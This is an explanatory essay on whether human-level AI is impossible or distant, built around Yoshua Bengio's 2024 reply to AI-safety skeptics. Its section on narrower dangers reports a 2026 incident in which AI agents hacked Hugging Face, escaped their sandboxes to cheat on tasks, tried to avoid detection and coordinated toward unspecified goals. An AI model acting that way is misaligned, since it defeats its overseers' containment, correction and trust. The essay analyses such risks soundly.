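# The "AGI is impossible or far away" objection and Yoshua Bengio's reply

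## The objection and the essay that answers it

The "AGI is impossible or far away" objection is a common reason for dismissing warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. People who raise it think that machines as capable as humans will never exist, or not for many decades, and conclude that nobody needs to do anything about them now. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answered them in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay he published on his website on 9 July 2024.

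Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. He is the most cited living scientist in any field, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yoshua Bengio*. In 2023, he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, according to the page *Yoshua Bengio* from LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safe-by-design AI. LawZero grew out of that decision in 2025.

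Here, following Bengio, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding tasks that require physical action. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) clearly surpasses human experts across those tasks. Both definitions concern what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious.

Other writers define AGI differently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), requires only that AGI perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. Some forecasting questions set an even lower threshold. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses one on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The test of parity was performance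 on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but they thought a milestone defined this way meant little for policy.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, best given as probabilities over a range of dates. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future, such as an irreversible dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues use the term only for extinction, which dominates the public argument. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them.

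### The objection in numbered form

With its steps written out, the objection runs:

1. An AI catastrophe of the feared kind requires AGI or something better.
2. AGI is impossible, or at least decades away.
3. If AGI is impossible or decades away, nobody needs to act on the risk now.

Therefore, people can set the risk aside.

Few skeptics state the whole argument in one place. This version is a reconstruction, like those Swoboda and colleagues make of other arguments they found scattered through interviews and opinion pieces. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise.

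Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and a formula of Bengio's shows why. In June 2023 he posted the essay's forerunner, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue between a skeptic who asks and a worried researcher who answers. It opens with a poll for experts. They are to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- P(A): within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a price a midsize company can afford.
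- P(B): if so, someone will deliberately give such a system a goal with catastrophic consequences.
- P(C): if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P(D): if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle factor is the chance that B or C or both occur, treating the two as independent. If, for illustration, P(B) and P(C) are both 0.5 and defences hold with a probability of 0.8, the risk is 7.5% when P(A) is 0.5 and 0.3% when P(A) is 0.02. If P(A) is zero, the risk is zero regardless of machine goals or human defences.

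If AGI is impossible, P(A) is zero over any period, but if it is only far away, P(A) is small for the next ten years and grows as the period lengthens. To show that AGI is impossible, a skeptic must identify something that general intelligence requires and no machine could have. Slow progress or the failure of one method would not be enough. Evidence that AGI is far away would have to come from current systems, their rate of improvement and the obstacles left. Even good evidence of this kind yields only a probability, which needs revising as the systems change. Premise 3 is trivial if AGI is impossible, because nobody has to prepare for it, but if AGI is far away, the premise needs a separate argument that people who start preparing later will still finish in time.

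Skeptics often add a third claim, that it is too early to regulate because nobody knows what AGI will look like. The skeptic in Bengio's FAQ asks whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared specific safety mechanisms for AGI to airbags designed before anyone had thought of cars. Someone could hold this view while expecting AGI next year, since it concerns AGI's form rather than its timing. Bengio wrote in the FAQ that he "used to think exactly like this", and he still granted that it is hard to write rules for something that does not yet exist. He answered that some rules do not depend on the details, just as governments regulate dangerous biological agents without knowing which pathogen someone might use.

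Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey puts the three claims under separate headings, as arguments from time, from uncertainty and from impossibility. They also distinguish skepticism, which admits some danger but doubts its extent, from denialism, which dismisses the danger. This helps classify the objection, because calling AGI impossible leads to denialism, while calling it far away need not. But they sort the arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the arguments are wrong, so the survey is more useful as a record of what skeptics have argued than as evidence against them.

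Swoboda and colleagues remark that skeptics have mostly made their case in the media and that hardly any scholarly publication develops it rigorously. They reconstruct three arguments to fill that gap, but this objection is not among them. Their remark needs some qualification. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts predictions of runaway machine intelligence, lists scholars who deny that machines will reach human-level intelligence any time soon, from Lucas in 1964 to Landgrebe and Smith in 2022. Premise 2 therefore has its own academic literature, but the step from there to "nothing needs to be done now" has had much less attention.

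### Bengio's essay

Bengio wrote the 2024 essay after a year of public debates, many of them with his friend Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him. For the previous seven months he had chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, for which more than 70 experts synthesized the research under a panel of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Bengio told Business Insider that he and LeCun both thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a few decades, so LeCun does not belong to the "impossible" camp. They disagree about what that prospect implies and how far present methods can go.

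Bengio's essay describes the danger in general terms, then gives thirteen replies, each to one type of skeptic. Most concern other matters, such as whether corporations will build only well-behaved systems, rivalry with China, or open-source AI. The first three are relevant to the objection that AGI is impossible or far away.

The first is for people who think AGI and ASI "are impossible or are centuries in the future". Bengio replies that remarks such as "AIs just predict the next word" and "AIs will never be conscious" confuse separate concepts. He argues that a system's danger depends on its capabilities and goals, regardless of how it works internally. He concludes that there are no scientific grounds for ruling AGI out. This is a much weaker claim than predicting that AGI will arrive, but it is enough to contest the "impossible" half of premise 2.

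The second reply's heading refers to people who expect AGI "only in many decades", but the argument Bengio states under it is the one about regulating too early. He gives two answers. The first, which bears on premise 2, is that nobody can be sure that adding something to current methods won't produce AGI. The second, which bears on premise 3, is that the date is unknown, while laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years if not decades to put in place. He calls the second answer the more important. It is also the stronger, because it would hold even if AGI were found to be probably distant, as long as an early arrival remained a real possibility.

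In his third reply, Bengio disputes premise 1 and addresses people who accept AGI but doubt ASI. He argues that matching the best people at AI research would be enough to make an AI dangerous, even if it lacked some other human abilities. Once trained, it could run as hundreds of thousands of copies working without pause, which might advance the field from AGI to ASI within months.

Thorstad disputes this. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues that explosive growth would not follow, because good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, between 1971 and 2014 only by adding large amounts of labour and capital, while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Bengio's copies would add an enormous amount of labour, but his essay does not settle whether this would outweigh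 the decline in what each copy discovers.

Premise 1 has a plainer weakness. Bengio had already noted in the FAQ that a virus, though hardly intelligent, could destroy humanity, and that an AI with strong language skills might manipulate or pay people to do harm on its behalf. Swoboda and colleagues likewise treat accidents and misuse as a separate path to extinction, and cite a 2022 demonstration that a drug-design system could easily be repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. None of these dangers requires AGI. A skeptic can defend the premise by limiting "the feared kind" of catastrophe to loss of control over a superior intelligence, but then the conclusion covers only that kind, and the risk from weaker systems remains.

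### Who has to prove what

Bengio's general reply to nearly all the skeptics is that anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence, because nobody currently knows how to make an AGI or ASI behave as its developers intend, and the possible losses include human extinction. He writes that most of the arguments he hears fall short of that standard "by a lot". He derives from this reasoning the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a grave harm is no reason to delay measures against it.

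The first of his two grounds matters only if AGI arrives, so a skeptic who accepts premise 2 can grant that nobody could control such a machine. But if the argument works, it raises the standard that premise 2 must meet, and "probably not soon" is no longer enough.

Thorstad thinks the burden of proof should fall on people who predict catastrophe, at least when they predict an intelligence explosion, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, but in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom it does so in under 18 months. Thorstad does not extend this criticism to predictions of AGI itself, which he regards as still open to debate. His demand for evidence therefore applies to Bengio's third reply but not to the first two.

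Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who call for restrictions must justify their estimates of the risk. They find no justification. Participants in a forecasting tournament in late 2022 spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also notes that such estimates have little empirical evidence behind them.

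The philosopher Huw Price gives the fullest defence of Bengio's side in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Emergency rooms treat a possible heart attack as real until it is ruled out, and accept many false alarms, because a missed case may be fatal. Price's cautionary example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 after its contractor's managers overruled engineers who warned that cold would damage the seals. He concludes that the case for dismissing an existential risk has to be exceptionally strong, because wrongly dismissing one would be worse than any other mistake.

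Others appeal to existing safety rules. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), mature high-risk industries already require the developer to show that risks stay below an acceptable level, and Yampolskiy had earlier placed the same duty on AI developers in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). The comparison helps less against premise 2 than it seems to, because an aircraft maker has an aircraft to certify, whereas the skeptic argues that AGI does not exist and will not for a long time. Price concedes that "AGI is not launching tomorrow".

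His rule also needs a minimum probability, or any prediction of a terrible enough outcome would deserve attention, however unlikely it was. Price and Bengio both reply that the probabilities are far from tiny, and Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust such estimates. But their distrust does little to support the objection, because if nobody can forecast what advanced AI will do, a confident claim that AGI is decades away needs justification too.

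The two camps are partly answering different questions. Bengio asks when someone could justifiably stop worrying, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask when a government could justifiably restrict AI development. They still favour policies that would help even if the risk proved negligible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the successor to the synthesis that Bengio was chairing when he wrote the essay, describes an "evidence dilemma": policies made on thin evidence may fail or do harm, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. It seems reasonable, then, to demand a stronger case for measures that would sacrifice more. An emergency room can tolerate false alarms because an unnecessary examination does little harm. The same is true of safety research and monitoring, so a credible chance of AGI within the time needed to prepare is enough to justify them. A halt to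 AI development would sacrifice a great deal, and its advocates need a much fuller argument than the skeptics' failure to prove that AGI is far off.

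## Whether human-level AI is impossible

A sound proof that AGI is impossible would meet Bengio's demand for very strong evidence, but most people who call AGI impossible argue less formally. They point to a feature of current systems, or a human quality that machines seem to lack, and infer a permanent limit from it.

### Word prediction, consciousness and "true intelligence"

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Skeptics conclude that it only recombines what people have written. Emily Bender and colleagues coined "stochastic parrots" for this view in 2021. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reads the phrase as a comparison with n-gram models, older programs that pick each word using statistics about the few words before it. This is the strongest form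 of the argument, because n-gram models have definite limits. One with a fixed window cannot add arbitrarily long whole numbers, because the digits of a long enough number don't all fit in the window. If language models were just larger n-gram models, they would have hard limits too.

The comparison doesn't prove that human-level AI is impossible. Guerzhoy points to mathematical results suggesting that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so what matters is whether training finds them. A simple training goal doesn't rule that out. Natural selection favours only what helps organisms reproduce, yet it produced the human brain. Developers also train models to do more than predict. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described a second stage of training by trial and error, which strengthens whatever behaviour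 solves checkable problems, completes tasks with software tools or wins human raters' approval.

The argument from consciousness is that general intelligence requires inner experience, which no machine could have. The physicist Roger Penrose has a more rigorous argument for a related conclusion. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so the mind must do something that no ordinary computer can. But he assumes that mathematicians reason consistently and can know that they do. Mathematicians make mistakes, and Gödel's limit would not apply to a computer that also made mistakes.

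"True intelligence" is the vaguest of the three phrases, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give it a definite meaning in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. A person can play chess, work out why the opponent left the room angrily, and later use the episode in a novel. On this view, human intelligence is the ability to apply any belief to any new problem, and a system could do well on a long list of separate tests without having it.

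In his 2024 essay, Bengio concedes that AI systems lack true intelligence if the phrase means "the way humans are intelligent", but he calls this a distraction from what the systems can do. He says that consciousness is poorly understood and that nobody has shown AGI to need it. He adds that goals are not mysterious, since AI systems that pursue goals already exist. He had noted in the FAQ that the goal in most of these systems is a reward function, a formula that scores the system's actions.

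This works against anyone who argues that a system must be harmless because of how it operates. It is less effective against a skeptic who says that the way a system operates limits what it can do, and all three arguments say that in their strongest forms. Guerzhoy sorts such arguments by the limit they assert:

- **Uncomputable:** no ordinary computer could produce language at a human level. Penrose's argument implies this.
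- **Intractable:** a computer could do it in principle, but would need an impossible amount of time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this possibility, because working out which beliefs matter to a new situation is intractable in general.
- **Unlearnable:** a suitable program exists, but training cannot find it from a feasible amount of data.
- **Beyond the network's capacity:** no setting of the network's parameters would do the job. The "stochastic parrots" comparison belongs here.
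- **A category error:** producing language is not a computation at all.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments amount to claiming that something is "unlearnable", including LeCun's complaint that language models lack a model of the world. Even those he could state mathematically were far from proven. They are conjectures about what training will achieve, and later systems can refute them.

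### What the brain proves

In the FAQ, Bengio says there is a scientific consensus that brains are biological machines, and no evidence that building machines at least as intelligent as people is inherently impossible. Human intelligence exists, so the laws of physics permit it. A skeptic who says "never" must either deny that the brain is a physical machine or identify something in living tissue that no machine could reproduce. Even Penrose's argument, if it worked, would rule out only ordinary computers, and engineers might still build a machine that used whatever physics the brain uses.

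The argument shows that human-level AI is possible in principle, but not that present methods can achieve it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, but they quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Bengio agreed in the FAQ that AI was still "missing fundamental pieces".

Guerzhoy bases a further argument on the brain's existence. Computer scientists widely believe, without proof, that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have no fast method of solution even though a proposed solution can be checked quickly. If this is true, and if no feasible physical process could produce beings with human-level language, then the evolution of people on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy thinks it more sensible to doubt one of these two assumptions. This is a fair challenge to anyone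 who says that intelligence is intractable by any route. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so a process can be feasible in this sense and still exceed any company's budget.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues make the skeptics' strongest formal argument. They say they have proved that machine learning cannot produce human-level AI in practice. Their proof concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning, which is faced by a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia.

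The engineer can draw as many examples as desired from a probability distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed size K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

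The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random, so the program only has to beat chance by ε(n). The engineer only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if 16 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1.5625% of the time. With n = 100 and ε = 1/n², a program that succeeded 1.5725% of the time would pass.

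The engineer also has perfect data, may use any learning method, existing or future, and knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these generous conditions so that a negative result would apply even more strongly to real engineers, whose data are messy.

The Ingenia theorem is the claim that AI-by-Learning is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which a laptop finishes at once. For the same n, a method that needed 2ⁿ steps would take about 40,000 years on a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second. Intractable problems may be easy when n is small, but the number of steps soon becomes impractically large as n grows.

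The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example pairs a string of n bits with a single bit. The solver is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so different, given a standard assumption closely related to P ≠ NP.

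Van Rooij and colleagues then connect the two problems with a reduction, a recipe that turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another:

1. Suppose that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in a feasible time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to M, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
3. Run M many times and test every program that it produces on fresh examples.
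4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, at least some runs of M will produce a program that does better than chance. If none exists, nothing M produces can pass the test. The recipe would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in feasible time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that AGI is inevitable are false, and that any system built within the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only seems human. They add that building one ability at a time would not help, because combining the abilities would also be intractable.

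### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. The supposed method M learns from human behaviour, but the reduction gives it examples from an arbitrary source. M might succeed with the human data and fail with the other examples, in which case there is no contradiction.

The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at have regularities that random pixels lack. Learning methods can exploit this structure through their inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, seem to learn well from photographs because their design suits natural images.

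Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that they meant the distribution D to be arbitrary, and their appendix does require M to work for any distribution. The proof can then work, but it would no longer be about people and shows only that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy's simplest test of the proof is to apply it to another problem. Its mathematics doesn't refer to human beings, so a reader can replace situations with pictures and behaviours with labels. The same steps then "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. A defender might object to this example because ImageNet's pictures have a fixed size, while intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. Guerzhoy's other example, sorting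 pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below a threshold, avoids this objection because the task is easy at any size. The same proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn it.

The rebuttal does not show that machines can learn human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy says so, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Perhaps nobody will ever find the right inductive bias. Someone might also repair the proof by defining human-like behaviour mathematically and showing that it includes the hard cases. For instance, people can do encryption by hand, and no learner could predict the results without the secret key. But failing to guess a secret key is hardly a failure of intelligence, so a repaired proof would need hard cases where failure does indicate a lack of intelligence.

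Guerzhoy's paper later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest, two of the theorem's authors, have since restated it without mentioning the objection. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. In a footnote, they allow that AI may mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks" and deny only that it can do so across all domains.

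Even if the theorem were repaired, it would bear only indirectly on AGI in Bengio's sense. It concerns programs that learn to act as people do, whereas Bengio asks whether a system performs as well as experts. A program could fail to be human-like precisely because it found a better proof or chess move than any person would. Trial-and-error training also lets a model learn from whether its answers are right, information that samples of human behaviour may not contain. The theorem therefore does not establish the "impossible" half of premise 2. How well learning methods suit the problem remains an open question that only evidence about actual systems can answer.

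### Matching people without surpassing them

Some skeptics accept that AGI is possible but think that nothing can exceed human intelligence. Bengio admits that nobody can disprove this, but he considers it very unlikely, because there is no scientific reason to believe it and computers already beat people at many specialized tasks.

Bengio argues that copies of an AI that can do AI research could soon produce ASI. Training a model is expensive, but the developer can then run many copies of it, just as GPT-4 served millions of people at once. If each copy worked at human speed around the clock, 100,000 copies would work as many hours as 420,000 people with a 40-hour week. Bengio applies the same reasoning to robotics, which lags behind other AI abilities. An AGI with the skills of a robotics researcher could help advance that field too.

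The number of hours probably overstates the gain. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so 100,000 of them may have far fewer distinct ideas than 100,000 people would. They would also compete for the computing power that experiments require. These limits, together with Thorstad's point about the falling productivity of research, make it much less certain that AGI would lead to ASI within months than that AGI could be copied.

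Bengio borrows another argument from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Identical digital networks can each train on different data, then share what they have learned by exchanging their parameters, the numbers that store a network's knowledge. Bengio says in the FAQ that computers can exchange trillions of parameters this way, while people communicate through language at a few bits per second. At five bits per second, a person would need about 100,000 years to recite a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. A group of networks can therefore learn from far more data than a person could study in a lifetime, such as most of the internet.

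Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, rejects Hinton's argument. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Jordan breaks the argument into steps: scientists have worked out how the brain works, they can reproduce it in silicon, they can copy it at will, and combining what the copies learn produces exponential growth and then superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," he says, and he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term.

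Jordan gives no reasons for rejecting the individual steps, and they are not equally doubtful. He has good reason to deny that anyone has worked out how the brain works, but Bengio's version of the argument does not require that anyone has. According to the FAQ, digital computing would have its advantages even if people never fully understood their own intelligence. Copying a trained model and training one across many machines are both routine. Jordan's doubt about exponential growth is the strongest, because sharing knowledge quickly does not guarantee that new knowledge will keep arriving at the same rate. The copying arguments make it plausible that AI could surpass people, but they do not show how far or how fast.

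### Whether danger requires general intelligence

Weaker systems would still be dangerous even if AGI were proved impossible, and those dangers already count against premise 1. In the FAQ, Bengio lists strategic reasoning, persuasion, research into new technologies, and hacking as the skills that would make an AI a major threat. A system might have some of these skills and lack others. Bengio suggests that if it could not act physically, criminal gangs might do well-paid jobs for it without knowing that an AI was paying them.

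In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident gave both sides a real case to discuss. Bengio, discussing that summer's incidents as a group, says that agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. He attributes this behavior to training that rewards success, which produces systems that search for whatever actions achieve their goals. He says this explanation does not depend on consciousness.

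LeCun blames the people who ran the agents for the incidents, which he considers "totally preventable" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He says the agents did exactly what they had been asked to do, and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. Jordan likewise told Cerf that OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and had encouraged the behaviour. He compared this with chemical engineering, where nobody would allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

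The two explanations are partly compatible, because flaws in the sandbox explain how agents could get out, and the agents' training explains why they would exploit those flaws. LeCun and Bengio differ over what to expect next. If poor containment was the whole problem, better engineering should solve it. If Bengio is right, more capable agents will also be better at finding the next weakness, so containment will have to keep improving as they do.

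Neither explanation requires the agents to be AGI, so the incident counts against the idea that AI below that level can't do serious harm on its own. But it was far from a catastrophe, and people could investigate it afterwards. A skeptic who limits premise 1 to permanent loss of control must still explain why a combination of narrower skills, such as hacking and persuasion, would never be enough to cause it.

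## Whether human-level AI is far away

If AGI is possible, premise 2 is true only if AGI is at least decades away. People who claim this usually accept that AI has improved quickly, but argue that it still lacks something essential that nobody knows how to supply.

### What language models lack

Yann LeCun makes the best-known case of this kind. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he left Meta to build "world models" at his startup, AMI Labs, because he thinks language models are a dead end. A world model predicts how a system's surroundings will change if it takes a particular action. A machine with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, which planning requires.

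LeCun set out the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said language models learn well from text, images and video but have no reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that many ten-year-olds can do untrained, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. In IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he explains that predicting the next word works in programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most of the real world is much less so. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

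LeCun thinks that outside mathematics and software, AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated. He expects progress to come gradually and in many separate fields, so he rules out a superhuman system appearing suddenly (박, 2026, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). By late November he was saying that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). In talks over the past few years, he has supported this by saying that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

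The comparison is weaker than it looks because people who are blind from birth receive almost none of those bytes and are no less intelligent for it. Leading models also learn from images and video, as LeCun himself said in Seoul. His examples of robots and cars matter less here because Bengio's definition of AGI excludes physical tasks, and an AI could surpass every expert in law, programming and AI research without being able to clear a table.

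LeCun's point about planning is more serious. Lawyers and managers also have to foresee what their actions will lead to, so a system that can't do this should fail at long office jobs as well as at housework. But even if he is right about language models, AGI need not be decades away. He is criticizing one method, and his own company exists to build its replacement. He has said human-level AI is plausible within a few years to a few decades.

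Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, gives reasons for long timelines that don't require language models to be a dead end. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which he recorded on 3 July, Wiblin said that the year's evidence had shortened his own timeline by about a year. He still saw a real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s, for four reasons:

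1. Nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve AI without human help. Excellent coding is not enough, and the rest might include the insight of the very best researchers.
2. Current models may lack crucial abilities that present methods can hardly teach, such as learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations or having original ideas.
3. Developers get their best results by training models on tasks that a computer can check. Nobody has published good evidence on how far this improves other work, such as running a small business.
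4. AI might take over AI research without speeding it up much, because experiments would still need scarce computer chips.

Wiblin adds that AI companies have been growing partly by taking chips and memory from other industries, and that by around 2030 there will be little left to take. His points about chips and research skills concern how fast AI could improve itself, so they matter most to people who expect AGI to come from self-improvement. His other two points make it possible to test LeCun's worry by comparing how AI performs on checkable and uncheckable work.

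### Bengio's reply

In the 2024 essay, Bengio concedes that the chatbots of the time reasoned and planned worse than people, and that closing the gap might take new breakthroughs. He first replies that adding "some trick" to current methods might be enough. In the FAQ, his imagined skeptic objects that research is like climbing a mountain and finding a higher one behind it. Bengio calls this "very true", but answers that the next mountain may or may not exist and that companies are spending billions of dollars to find out.

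This step is correct, but showing that a quick breakthrough is possible doesn't show how likely it is. Nobody could rule one out in 1965 either, when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

Bengio then offers some evidence that human-level AI is likely. He presents a chart of rising AI scores on tests of vision, speech, language and mathematics between 2000 and 2024, many of which had passed the human level. He finds it misleading to talk as though AI will stay at its present level. The trends are real, but the tests cover narrow skills that are easy to score, and a system could pass them all without being able to do a whole job.

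Bengio also points out that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI researchers, himself included, thought such abilities were decades away. Experts' intuitions are therefore poor evidence that AGI is distant, and Simon's mistake shows that they are also poor evidence that it is near. Bengio concludes that progress could continue at the same rate, or it could stall and AGI could take decades, so people should plan for both. This is much easier to defend than a prediction that AGI will arrive soon, and it is enough to answer a skeptic who rules that out.

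Bengio's own estimates have sometimes been narrower. Before ChatGPT, he expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years. In June 2023 he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years, or mid-2028 to mid-2043. If he divided the remaining 5% equally between the two ends, he was allowing only a 2.5% chance that it would take longer than 20 years. That fits poorly with his advice a year later to take seriously the possibility that progress will stall for decades.

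Bengio's statements in 2026 are closer to the advice. In January he described a range of outcomes, from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology runs into unforeseen limits, according to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026). In an April interview with Wiblin, he said that the uncertainty is enormous, and that after ChatGPT he could no longer tell himself that serious risks were far off (80000_Hours, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 2026).

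### GPT-4's knowledge and AlphaGo's planning

Bengio also conjectured in the essay that the breakthrough that AI needed would combine GPT-4's knowledge and language skills with the planning ability of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Later events have partly tested this conjecture. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and searched ahead through possible moves and replies. It improved by playing against itself and strengthening whatever led to wins. But it knew only Go, and its programmers had coded the rules into it.

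OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model", in September 2024, two months after the essay. Developers train such a model by having it write out long chains of steps toward an answer, then making the kinds of chains that succeed more likely. The method adds two features of AlphaGo to a language model: trial-and-error learning from clear success or failure, and extra computation before each decision. It lacks AlphaGo's explicit search and, more importantly, the rules that let AlphaGo compute exactly what each move would do. A reasoning model has to predict consequences from what it has learned, and LeCun sees this as the weakness.

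Progress still sped up. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose steadily from 2022 to 2024 and then two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived, although other analyses of the data show a smaller change. In late 2025, AI agents suddenly became good enough to take on substantial programming projects. Wiblin knew of no advance in world models, or in learning continuously from experience, that could explain the improvement, so more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had apparently been enough.

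This supports Bengio's claim that modest additions to existing methods can produce large advances, and it should make anyone less confident that a particular obstacle will last. But if the conjecture meant that nothing else was missing, it looks weaker, because developers have had the combination for over two years and their models still fall short of experts at some kinds of cognitive work.

### How long a task AI can complete

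The most closely watched trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues there (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best models then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

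At that rate, the horizon would have reached about six hours by now. Instead, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, the horizon would reach a full working year of 2,000 hours around September 2028.

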